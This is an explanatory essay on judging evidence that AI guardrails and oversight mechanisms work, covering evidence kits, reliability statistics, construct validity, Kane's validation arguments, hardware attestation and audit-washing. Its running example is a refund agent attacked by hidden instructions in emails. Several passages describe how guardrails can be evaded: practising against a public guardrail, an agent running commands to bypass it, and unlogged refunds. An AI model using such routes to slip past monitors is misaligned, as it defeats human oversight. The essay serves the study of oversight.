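# Internal consistency and validity in the evidence for AI oversight mechanisms

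## What an evidence kit contains, and what consistency and validity mean

An oversight mechanism is anything people use to catch or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI system, such as an automated filter, a monitor that reads the system's actions, or a human reviewer who approves payments. A guardrail is an automated oversight mechanism that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Developers and auditors increasingly publish evidence kits, which contain the material behind their conclusion that a guardrail works. Customers, regulators and other researchers read these kits, and many of them will never run the tests themselves.

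An evidence kit can be complete, unaltered and free of contradictions and still give its readers no reason to think that anyone is safer. Safety depends on what happens when the system runs, and showing that the records agree with each other doesn't establish that. It takes further evidence. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and they have argued for more than seventy years about what evidence is needed to establish what they call validity.

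### The parts of a kit

In an invented but ordinary case, a company runs an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. Attackers hide instructions in emails, hoping the agent will obey them. The company adds a guardrail that inspects each refund before it is issued, then runs a guardrail trial in which the agent processes the same emails with the guardrail off and with it on.

The kit starts with a claim, for example that the guardrail cuts the share of attack emails leading to an unauthorised refund from 20% to 4%. It also contains the test cases, such as 300 attack emails and 100 ordinary ones. The ordinary ones matter because a guardrail that blocked every refund would look perfect on the attacks. The logs record each run: the email, the versions of the model and the guardrail, the refund the agent proposed, the guardrail's decision and the outcome. The scores give a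 verdict on each run. A script can produce the score when the outcome is a bank transfer, but a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores the outputs of an AI system) has to do it when the outcome needs interpretation. Analysis code adds up the verdicts, here 60 unauthorised refunds out of 300 without the guardrail and 12 out of 300 with it. Finally, the kit contains hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, so anyone who holds the original hashes can detect later edits.

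"Evidence kit" is not a standard term, and some writers prefer "evidence bundle" or "evidence package". In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a "minimum action-evidence bundle" for actions an AI agent takes that change something outside itself, and they classify traces, replays and audit evidence as "assurance". A safety case also includes a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

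Researchers who draw on measurement theory divide the same material differently. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of test cases an instrument, the number it yields a measurement, the interpretation of that number in context an evaluation, and whatever somebody then asserts about the system a claim. In one of its examples, the measurement is a count of a language model's harmful outputs. When the test cases are high-stakes medical questions, the count becomes an evaluation of safety in that domain, which somebody might then use to claim that the system is ready for deployment. The wider the gap between what the tester measured and what the claim is about, the more evidence the claim needs. In the refund case, "12 of 300" needs very little evidence, "the guardrail stops most hidden instructions" needs much more, and "our customers are safer" needs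 more still, even though somebody could cite the same spreadsheet for all three.

### Three properties that go by "internal"

A reader who hears that a kit is "internally consistent" or that a trial is "internally valid" could take either phrase in several ways.

Artifact consistency means that the parts of the kit agree with each other. An auditor checks it by recomputing the totals from the logs, rerunning the analysis code and comparing the hashes. If the summary lists 12 unauthorised refunds, the kit fails if the logs contain 15 and passes if they also contain 12, regardless of what the 300 emails were like.

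Item consistency is the degree to which scores on a test's items rise and fall together. In psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, it is called internal consistency. In the refund case, it concerns whether systems that fall for one attack email tend to fall for the others. In *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), the relevant quantities are variances across the systems under test, so a kit that covers one guardrail, run once, has no item consistency to report. A developer who quotes a figure for it must have run several guardrails or several versions of one.

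An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference in outcomes. Suppose the company ran its emails without the guardrail in March and with it in June, but replaced the underlying model in May. The newer model may ignore hidden instructions more often than the old one. The guardrail may then have contributed nothing to the fall from 20% to 4%, even though the fall is real, the logs record it accurately, and every hash matches. The company could not fix this by checking the files against one another, but it could by running both arms on the same model in the same period, with the guardrail as the only difference.

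### Cronbach's alpha and the long test

Item consistency has a standard statistic, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach presented in *Coefficient alpha and the internal structure of tests* (1951). Its standardized form, as *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives it, is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation with one another.

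The formula comes from adding up variances. Put every item on a scale with variance 1. The total of k items then has variance k + k(k − 1)r, where the k comes from the items taken singly and the rest from the covariance between pairs. Alpha is the covariance part divided by the whole, times a small correction of k/(k − 1). The single-item part grows in step with k and the covariance part grows roughly with k squared, so in a long enough test even a faint correlation takes over. (The standardized form suits totals of standardized item scores, as Cortina (1993) points out. For a raw count of passes, where some items vary much more than others, the version that uses the actual item variances is the right one.)

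A longer test can look far more consistent even when its items are less related. With 40 items and an average correlation of 0.1, alpha is 4 / 4.9, or about 0.82. With 400 items and an average correlation of 0.05, it is 20 / 20.95, or about 0.95. At a correlation of 0.05, the result on one item accounts for only 0.25% of the variance in another.

The 0.95 means that, if the 400 items are a fair sample of some larger pool, another 400 from that pool would rank the tested systems in nearly the same order. It is a mistake to also read it as a sign that the items all measure the same thing. This mistake is easy to make with AI tests because they are long by the standards of psychology. Agent-SafetyBench, a test of AI agents that Koch and Wellbrock discuss, has 2,000 test cases, and at that length an average correlation of 0.0045 between items would be enough for an alpha of 0.9.

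A test can also have a high alpha while measuring several unrelated things. The review *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats Cortina's example of a scale that covers three independent dimensions, with items that correlate at 0.30 within each. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, only because the scale is longer. If the 300 attack emails fell into three families of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family and none between them, alpha would be 0.91. A guardrail might block two of the families and miss the third completely, and neither alpha nor the overall block rate would show it. Items must be interrelated for a test to measure a single trait, as *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains, but this is not enough to establish that the test does so.

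Writing items that correlate strongly can make a test worse. Truong and Koyejo imagine a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would be extremely consistent and nearly worthless. Three hundred paraphrases of the same hidden instruction would be a milder version of this problem. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "high internal consistency may lower validity", and their reasoning applies here too. Correlations between items support an interpretation only if the theory of the attribute predicts them. A theory of "resistance to hidden instructions" may well predict that different attacks exploit different weaknesses, in which case a good test should show low correlations.

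Psychologists have known this for decades and still rely on alpha. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, a critique of how researchers build questionnaires, cites a systematic review that found alpha was often the only psychometric evidence authors reported for their scales.

### What reliability can and cannot do

Alpha is one estimate of reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Classical test theory splits each observed score X into a true score T and a random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Reliability helps in judging small differences between scores. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of a single score is then 5 × √0.10, about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval reaches about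 3.2 points either way. Two systems whose scores differ by less than that could easily change places on a rerun. Few benchmark articles give readers the information to check for this. A review of 445 such articles, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of them.

Reliability also puts a ceiling on validity. Suppose X is a guardrail's test score and Y is a criterion, some outside measure of what the test is supposed to predict, such as the ratings that expert attackers give after a week of trying to break the guardrail. If the random errors in X and Y are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y but do add to the variance of each. It follows that

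correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T_X, T_Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

and since the correlation between the true scores cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root. With a reliability of 0.95 for the test and 0.60 for the experts, the ceiling is about 0.75. Lengthening the test until its reliability is perfect raises the ceiling only to 0.77, because the noise that matters is now in the experts. (The bound does depend on independent errors. If the same erratic LLM judge scored both X and Y, their shared mistakes could push the observed correlation above it.)

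The formula sets no minimum for the correlation, which is zero if the true scores are unrelated, however reliable both measures are. The name "true score" is misleading, because a true score is only the average a system would obtain over many repetitions, and it includes any error that recurs every time. For example, a judge that always prefers longer answers raises the true scores of long-winded systems. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a coding benchmark with an alpha of 0.93 whose questions turn out to come from a popular tutorial site. The models with the highest scores are those that trained on the site, so the benchmark is a very reliable measure of memorisation.

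### Validity, from Cronbach and Meehl to Messick

Finding such a fault requires looking at what the scores mean. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what developers should investigate before publishing a test, and it identified four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity if they correlate with one measured at the same time. It has content validity if its items fairly sample a defined domain. The fourth type, construct validity, was new and applied to tests of attributes that no available criterion fully captures. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, wrote the paper that explained it.

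"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Its running example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. But if someone offers it as proof that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations, such as that the test might measure academic ambition. Deciding between them requires working out what else each explanation predicts and checking those predictions. The paper calls the set of laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observations the construct's nomological network, and holds that a construct with no such ties to observation has no place in science.

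The same approach applies to the refund guardrail. Its score might reflect detection of malicious instructions or a reaction to the word "ignore". The developer can distinguish these explanations by testing attacks that avoid the word and innocent emails that contain it. If the guardrail lets the reworded attacks through, that suggests it relies on the word, which the developer could not have learned by inspecting the original 300 logs.

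Cronbach and Meehl were just as wary of criteria. They describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that rating over the test it is supposed to validate. They write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A test may support some conclusions but not others, so the developer has to state the proposed interpretation, how well it is supported, and by what public evidence. If a kit has immaculate logs but no stated interpretation, readers have to work out for themselves which conclusions the logs support.

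Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, combined the separate types of validity into one concept in his chapter *Validity* (1989), and restated his account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support both the interpretations of scores and the actions based on them. It is a property of what the scores mean, which depends on who took the test and in what setting. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he called it "a matter of degree, not all or none", and said it can be revised as new findings arrive.

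Messick named two ways a test can go wrong, and both apply to tests of guardrails. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow, as when every attack email is in English. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the attribute being measured affects the scores, as when all the attack emails share a template that the guardrail has learned to recognise. This second fault produces repeatable differences between systems, so it can raise reliability while undermining the interpretation of the scores.

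His more contested step was to count the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep consequences on their list but, unlike him, do not treat everything on it as part of construct validity. The dispute matters in practice for an evidence kit, because a kit is meant to help somebody decide whether to rely on a guardrail. If that decision is bad, it is unclear whether it counts against the evidence or only against the person who made it.

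Later thinking about this kind of evidence has produced three views. One is that a reader must first be able to confirm that the records are genuine, by attestation (signed proof that a particular program really ran) or other means. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed the view that every inference between a score and a decision needs its own support. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores.

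## The view that evidence must first be checkable

The case for putting checkability first starts from claims that nobody can assess. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) report one of their own in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*. They tested whether a language model of 642 million parameters answered more questions correctly than one of 252 million, and the models scored 8.8% and 8.0% respectively. They later found that the scoring program had counted spurious matches as right answers. Rescoring would have been simple with the models' original answers, but those were no longer available. Without them, no theory of what the scores mean can establish whether the larger model is better, worse or the same.

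In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) defines a claim about an AI agent as auditable if its issuer fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the obtainable records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule. The verdict can then be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify these things.

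Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The auditable version of the claim covers emails sent in March with attachments, and requires each to have a prior approval, held on a separate authorization server, that names the recipient and the file. For one email, the only trace of approval is a confirmation that the agent's own chat interface logged. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no approval for it, so this single email contradicts the claim. For another, the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable", however good the rest of the records are.

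People also need these records to argue about validity. Someone who suspects that the refund guardrail merely reacts to the word "ignore" has to see the emails and the guardrail's decisions to test this. If the company has deleted them, neither the critic nor the company can show who is right. Cronbach and Meehl asked for public evidence for the same reason.

Records also let outsiders check a claim without trusting whoever made it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early proposal for making developers' claims verifiable, points out that developers have good reasons to protect commercial secrets and personal data, and that the same reasons can lead them to evade scrutiny. Governments and researchers have since taken up the idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists auditability, the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify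 what an agent did, as a principle for AI agents. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao notes, the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim.

### Pinning files and recomputing numbers

An issuer pins a file by publishing its hash. This exposes later edits only if the issuer cannot quietly replace the hash too, so careful issuers deposit it with another party. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses the record of a human approval as an example. With a hash and an external timestamp, a reader can conclude that the record still matches what the issuer committed to and that the commitment existed by that time, but cannot tell whether the approver read the request.

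Pinning results with hashes achieves little if nobody can see the files. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026), a company report, gives hashes of 41 result files, but the company releases the files only under a non-disclosure agreement and deliberately withholds its methodology. The hashes would stop the company from swapping the files later, but the public cannot check them without the files. Even when the files are open, hashes and signatures do not prevent a dishonest reporter from inventing a run or selecting favourable outcomes, as *MemStrata* (2026) acknowledges about its own release.

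Logs can also be incomplete. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so that editing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. But a hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao proposes a second record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear, such as the log of the firm's mail gateway. In the refund case, the bank's list of transfers could serve as this record. An auditor would match it against the guardrail's log in both directions, and a transfer with no log entry would suggest that a refund had bypassed the guardrail.

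A reader who has the files can recompute the headline numbers. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, recomputed all 144 scores of twelve systems from saved results for individual test items, and no score moved by more than 0.011 on a scale of 0 to 100. The recomputation reused the judge's saved verdicts, so if the judge misgraded an answer, the new score contains the same mistake. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) warns that its own scripts verify the integrity of the files and the recorded numbers but do not test the judge's accuracy.

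Recomputation catches real errors. Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, describe a result whose margin of error was zero, which looked like extreme precision. When they checked the individual rows, they found that the analysis had repeated one overall difference many times instead of using a separate difference for each question. A reader with only the summary could not have discovered this error. They kept the result on file and downgraded it.

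The records have to be the right ones for the claim. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examines twelve claims about agent evaluations and tests whether each kind of evidence determines them, meaning that no contrary claim would fit the same evidence. Final scores, transcripts and generic signed receipts each determined none of the twelve, because they left out something the claim depended on, such as the rules of the test or what belonged in the batch. Evidence designed around the claims determined all twelve. The refund kit would have an equivalent gap if it contained 300 genuine logs but no record of how many emails the company originally ran. The company might have run 400 and dropped the 100 worst.

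Exact replay also does not cover steps that depend on a language model's randomness. *ClaimReceipt* reran 600 records from deterministic programs, and they matched at every stage. For another 792 records that involved a language model, it started the replay from the model's saved output, which it could hash but did not regenerate.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a format that combines both mechanisms. It pins every file and recomputes declared results offline, but an outside engineer found that Hill's verifier could pass a kit without comparing anything.

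### Attestation from isolated hardware

A reader who recomputes a score still has to trust that the run took place. Attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where a program runs out of the operator's reach. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The hardware can then use a key that the operator cannot extract to sign a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the program's output.

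*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety benchmarks on secure hardware. The auditor loads the test data and scoring code, the developer loads the model, and encryption hides each party's material from the other. The hardware runs the benchmark and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, code and data. The signed statement then goes into a public log, and a user can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that received the score. This makes it much harder to invent a run, but the benchmark itself may still be poor, and a developer could still advertise only its best results if nobody checks the log for the others.

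The prototype is also expensive to run. On a small model, it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Much of the difference arose because the isolated hardware had no graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version with suitable processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

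Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply the same technology to guardrails in live use. They worry that a developer may advertise a guardrail and then skip it or run a weakened version. Users of a remote agent cannot see the difference, and the developer may not want to reveal how the agent works.

In their system, the developer places a public guardrail inside a wrapper program whose source code is also public. The agent's inputs, outputs and calls to outside tools all pass through the wrapper. The hardware measures the wrapper, including the guardrail, when it loads. The agent loads afterwards and stays secret, so the measurement does not cover it. When the agent responds, the wrapper computes a hash of the user's input and the response, and the hardware signs a document containing this hash and the measurement.

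The user then checks that the signature traces back to the hardware provider (Amazon Web Services in the experiments), that the measurement equals the one the user computes from the public source code, and that the hash matches the input and response the user has. If all three checks pass, the user knows, without seeing the agent, that the response came from a program containing the advertised guardrail.

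Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification detected every case:

| What they altered | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of input and response | 100 of 100 |

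Perfect scores should be expected here, because changing the data changes the hash. The simulations test whether the team implemented the scheme correctly, and they included no attempt to get harmful content past the guardrail.

The paper reports that the protection added 34% to response times on average, with individual measurements between 25% and 38%. The four measurements it lists average 30%, but the two from its content-safety test average 34%, which may be the source of the reported figure. Signing took another tenth of a second and verification about five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because everything had to fit in memory. The delay seems tolerable for a chatbot talking to people, but the price may matter more to a small developer.

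The same paper also reports how well the guardrails worked, including Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. On unsafe content it had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, so for every 100 unsafe items, it would catch 54, miss 46 and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones. Every one of the misses could come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues write that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

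They also warn that because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can practise against it until the agent's harmful responses get through. An agent that can run commands inside the protected environment might also bypass the guardrail, so the wrapper must have no openings that allow this.

Two details of the experiments further limit what the proof covers. The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through a service outside the protected environment, so the attestation covered only the code that made the call, and a user would have to trust the service to run the right model. In the version where the chatbot itself requests the signature, the signed hash covers the response but not the user's input, so a user can confirm that the text came through the wrapper but not which question it answered.

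Attestation therefore moves trust from the developer to the hardware provider and any outside services. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" to describe a similar shift in ordinary auditing, where people trust the auditor instead of the organisation, and somebody must then audit the auditor. Moving trust is still worthwhile when the new party has less reason to lie. Amazon, for example, probably cares less than a small developer does about whether that developer's guardrail looks good.

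### Rebuilding one case

A chip cannot verify that a human reviewer did their job, so for decisions that involve people, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes proof drills in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a drill, staff reconstruct one recent case in which an AI system affected the outcome. They work within a time limit and use records that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end.

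The resulting case file has four parts. An audit trail gives the timestamped input, system output, action taken and any human edits. A record of the "system in force" identifies the model version, instructions, settings and approvals that applied at the time. A chain of reliance lists the inputs that shaped the outcome and their sources. The last part names the person responsible for review and records the checks made and any later changes. Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some workflows, with the limit depending on the risk.

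Suppose an examiner asks the refund company about one payment from last month. The company finds the email and the guardrail's decision, but an update has overwritten the old settings, so nobody can establish which rules the guardrail was applying. Even perfect hashes on the original trial's files would not have exposed this gap. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap that the company should fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. A successful drill is also limited evidence, because one well-documented case doesn't show how often the guardrail is wrong, and it is weaker evidence if the staff chose the case. The proposal rests on an analogy with cybersecurity exercises and a hypothetical example, so it is still unclear how much drills improve oversight in practice.

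### Kits that limit their own claims

Some authors try to keep readers from reading too much into a passed check. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) states what each type of evidence leaves unproven. For instance, a sender's signature supports the claim that the sender wrote a message but does not establish that anyone received it.

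*RAGWarrant* has a more general version, the claim ceiling. The software helps decide whether a new configuration of a question-answering system should replace the current one. It assigns every test to a class of evidence, and the class sets the broadest claim that the test can support. Four of its eight classes give the idea:

| Evidence | Broadest permitted claim | Claim ruled out |
|---|---|---|
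| Trial run of the software | The software runs and its files pass the checks | Better quality |
| Results on development data | A promising signal | Confirmation or readiness for production |
| Results on held-out public data, with the configuration frozen | A limited result for that data | Universal generalisation |
| Monitored use in production | A result for that environment | A general guarantee of safety |

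A program then compares the project's public wording with these ceilings. On this scale, the refund trial could support a claim about the 300 attack emails if the company had not tuned the guardrail on them, but not the broader claim that "our customers are safer".

An evidence gate blocks a claim until the required evidence exists. Verì (2026), in *Relic and Gumi*, built one for a companion chatbot. Its seven requirements include human ratings of the chatbot's output, an expert attempt to provoke failures and a longer study with users. The project meets three, so the gate blocks broad claims. A month-long pilot with two participants, one of them Verì, did not count as the user study. Verì also states that the gate checks the form of the evidence and whether it meets set thresholds, but does not establish construct validity, safety or effectiveness.

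In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, Srivastava (2026) writes, "Software tests show that code follows text, not that the method works." The tests can confirm that a program applies the method's rules as written. Whether those rules lead to better decisions is an empirical question, and Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses about it. He also warns that a record that satisfies every rule "can describe an unsafe system if the tests ...".

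His rules exclude some tempting conclusions. In an invented example, also about refunds, 25 forced attempts to exceed the refund limit all fail. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the attempts' success rate is still 13.7%, above the 10% threshold fixed beforehand, so the claim that the control works stays "unresolved". After 60 failed attempts, the upper end falls to 6.0%, and the claim counts as supported for that version of the system. Under his rules, evidence also expires when the system changes. *Assay* (2026) automates a simple form of this for software by tying each claim to hashes of the code it concerns, so editing the code makes the claim stale.

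A gate can only check for evidence that its designer thought of. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) applies gates to an agent's individual actions and blocks an action if any mandatory check fails or has an unknown result. In a test on 124 cases written by another vendor's model, which had not seen the rules, the gates let through 35 of 79 faults. Zabolotnii's explanation is that no decision rule can respond to a fault that has no detector. Evidence kits have the same weakness, because a list of requirements does not show which requirements are missing from it.

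### Audit-washing and the precondition reply

Critics worry that record-keeping will give weak systems undeserved credibility. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes audit-washing as the use of audits to create an impression of accountability without the substance. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) is particularly concerned about internal audits, which can produce assurances that outsiders cannot verify. Checkable kits help with that problem, but they may make the false impression more convincing, because a customer who cannot judge 300 attack emails can still see that every signature is valid.

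*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Angela Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) documents an example from forensic science. It studies a US standard for validating software that compares DNA from crime scenes with DNA from suspects, using five laboratories' published audit reports. All five could count as compliant while falling short of what the standard was meant to achieve. For example, the standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where tests had revealed failures, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Courts can still treat compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit such software's results, as the court did in *U.S. v. Anderson*.

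Defenders of checkability reply that accountability requires records, whatever else it requires. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability partly as the availability, accessibility and traceability of the data, decisions and processes that an audit needs. The DNA study partly supports this view, because the reports also omitted details that outsiders needed to verify their claims. Better records would have made the weak audits easier to expose, but they would not have fixed the standard's failure to require laboratories to set limits.

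The reply makes a good case that checkable records are necessary, but it does not answer the critics. They worry about what people will conclude from a passed check, and *Anderson* gives them some reason to. The same study, though, mentions two cases in which records protected defendants. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. They could do so because the laboratory had recorded that range. If the refund kit included a record that every attack email was in English, a company with Spanish-speaking customers could reject it on the same grounds.

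## The view that every inference from a score needs support

A company that rejects the refund kit because every attack email was in English can accept every record in the kit and still doubt the inference from how the guardrail handles English emails to how it would handle Spanish ones. Michael Kane built his account of validity around such inferences. He holds that people get from a score to a conclusion or a decision through a chain of inferences, that each inference rests on assumptions, and that people should be no more confident in the conclusion than in those assumptions.

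### Kane's two arguments

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) starts from the practical complaint that the professional standards of the 1980s gave test developers plenty of guidance on how to run particular studies but very little on which studies a given test needed. The standards also advised that more sources of evidence were better than fewer, which gave developers a reason to collect whatever was easiest. Since almost any study might have some bearing on a test, nobody could tell how much work remained. Kane quotes Cronbach's 1971 remark that a mere catalogue of a test's correlations is a "do-it-yourself kit" for readers, who have to work out for themselves what the scores mean.

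Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from a score to the conclusions or decisions people base on it. He first called these inferences and assumptions the interpretive argument, and in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) he calls them the interpretation/use argument. The evidence and reasoning for accepting them form a separate argument, the validity argument.

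Kane's main example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide whether new students start with calculus or with a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that students need algebra to succeed in calculus, that the test measures the algebra they need without much error, and that the cutoff score is in the right place. It also makes two assumptions that are easier to miss, which are that the remedial course improves students' performance in calculus and that students who passed the test would have gained little from the course. If the course is useless, sorting the students helps nobody, however accurate the test is. Kane thinks that most flaws in such arguments are doubtful assumptions, which are harder to find and fix than errors of logic, and that unstated assumptions cause the most trouble.

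By 2013 he had settled on four main inferences, which Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, lists as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. In the algebra example they work like this:

- Scoring goes from what the student wrote to a number. It assumes that the marking rule is sensible and that the markers applied it correctly.
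- Generalization goes from that number to the one the student would get on average over similar occasions. When the college reports that John got 60, it leaves out the date, the room and the name of the marker, as if any others would have done equally well.
- Extrapolation goes from the test to behaviour of a different kind, here from separate multiple-choice questions to using algebra in the middle of a calculus problem.
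- Decision goes from the student's readiness to a place in one of the two courses. It needs assumptions about values, such as how bad it is to hold back a student who would have passed calculus.

*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, lists item consistency, sample size and agreement between raters as evidence for generalization. A developer who reports high item consistency, such as an alpha of 0.95, has therefore supported only one of the four inferences.

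Later inferences also depend on earlier ones, but not the reverse. If the algebra test turns out to depend heavily on reading skill, the conclusion about algebra is in doubt, and so is every decision that relies on it. If the test measures algebra well but the calculus teachers cover the necessary algebra in class, the placement decision loses its justification, but the conclusion about algebra still holds. In the 2013 paper, Kane makes the general point that rejecting a use of a score doesn't necessarily invalidate the underlying interpretation, and that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use.

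He wrote in 1990 that an argument is "no stronger than its weakest links". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that he later compared an argument to a bridge with several spans, where one failing span can make the bridge useless even if the others are intact. Suppose an argument has six inferences, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If five are instead certain and the sixth has a 50% chance, the whole argument has a 50% chance, and further work on the other five can't raise it.

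Kane therefore tells developers to find and test the most doubtful assumption. A study of how students just above and below the cutoff do in calculus could add a lot, while more evidence that calculus requires algebra would add almost nothing, since most calculus problems are hard even to write down without algebraic notation. If the evidence contradicts an assumption, the developer can change the test, narrow the interpretation or abandon the project. An interpretation that survives can still be challenged, and Kane says its validity is never proven.

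### Adapting the argument to machine learning

Kane wrote about students, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply his approach to benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare machine learning models. They write the structure as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. In their procedure, researchers define the inference they want to draw and specify the conditions under which it would be valid. They then gather evidence for and against those conditions, limit the inference to what the evidence supports, and repeat the steps with the narrower inference.

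They split large inferences into five smaller ones that recur, so that researchers don't have to start from scratch each time. For each smaller inference, they give conditions that are together sufficient, though weaker conditions are sometimes enough.

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model's score on the test data is also its expected score on new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model; the cases are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
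| Extrapolation | The score also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualization | The score holds for the task in general, such as classifying images | The benchmark problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The best score that any tested model reached is about the best possible | The models are diverse and the dataset large; the data include the relevant features |
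| Decision | People should use a decision rule based on the scores for a given purpose | The rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful systemic effects |

Kane groups extrapolation and conceptualization together, although he notes that the first relies mainly on data and the second mainly on conceptual arguments. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate them because extrapolation concerns performance on other benchmarks, while conceptualization concerns performance on the underlying task.

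Freiesleben and Zezulka try the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When another team rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other new datasets gave a similar result. About 20% of the images also have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be wrong.

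A stable ranking would help a customer choose between two guardrails. But a company deciding whether to release a product needs to know how often harmful responses will get through. That is an absolute rate, like the accuracy scores that didn't carry over from ImageNet.

In their other case, the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades and whether the household was in material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. After the fourth step, the scores support only the claim that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor. The broader claim that nobody can predict how lives turn out lacks support because the data covered only 4,242 families while listing 12,942 features of each, and later interviews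 found influences that the survey had never recorded, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family.

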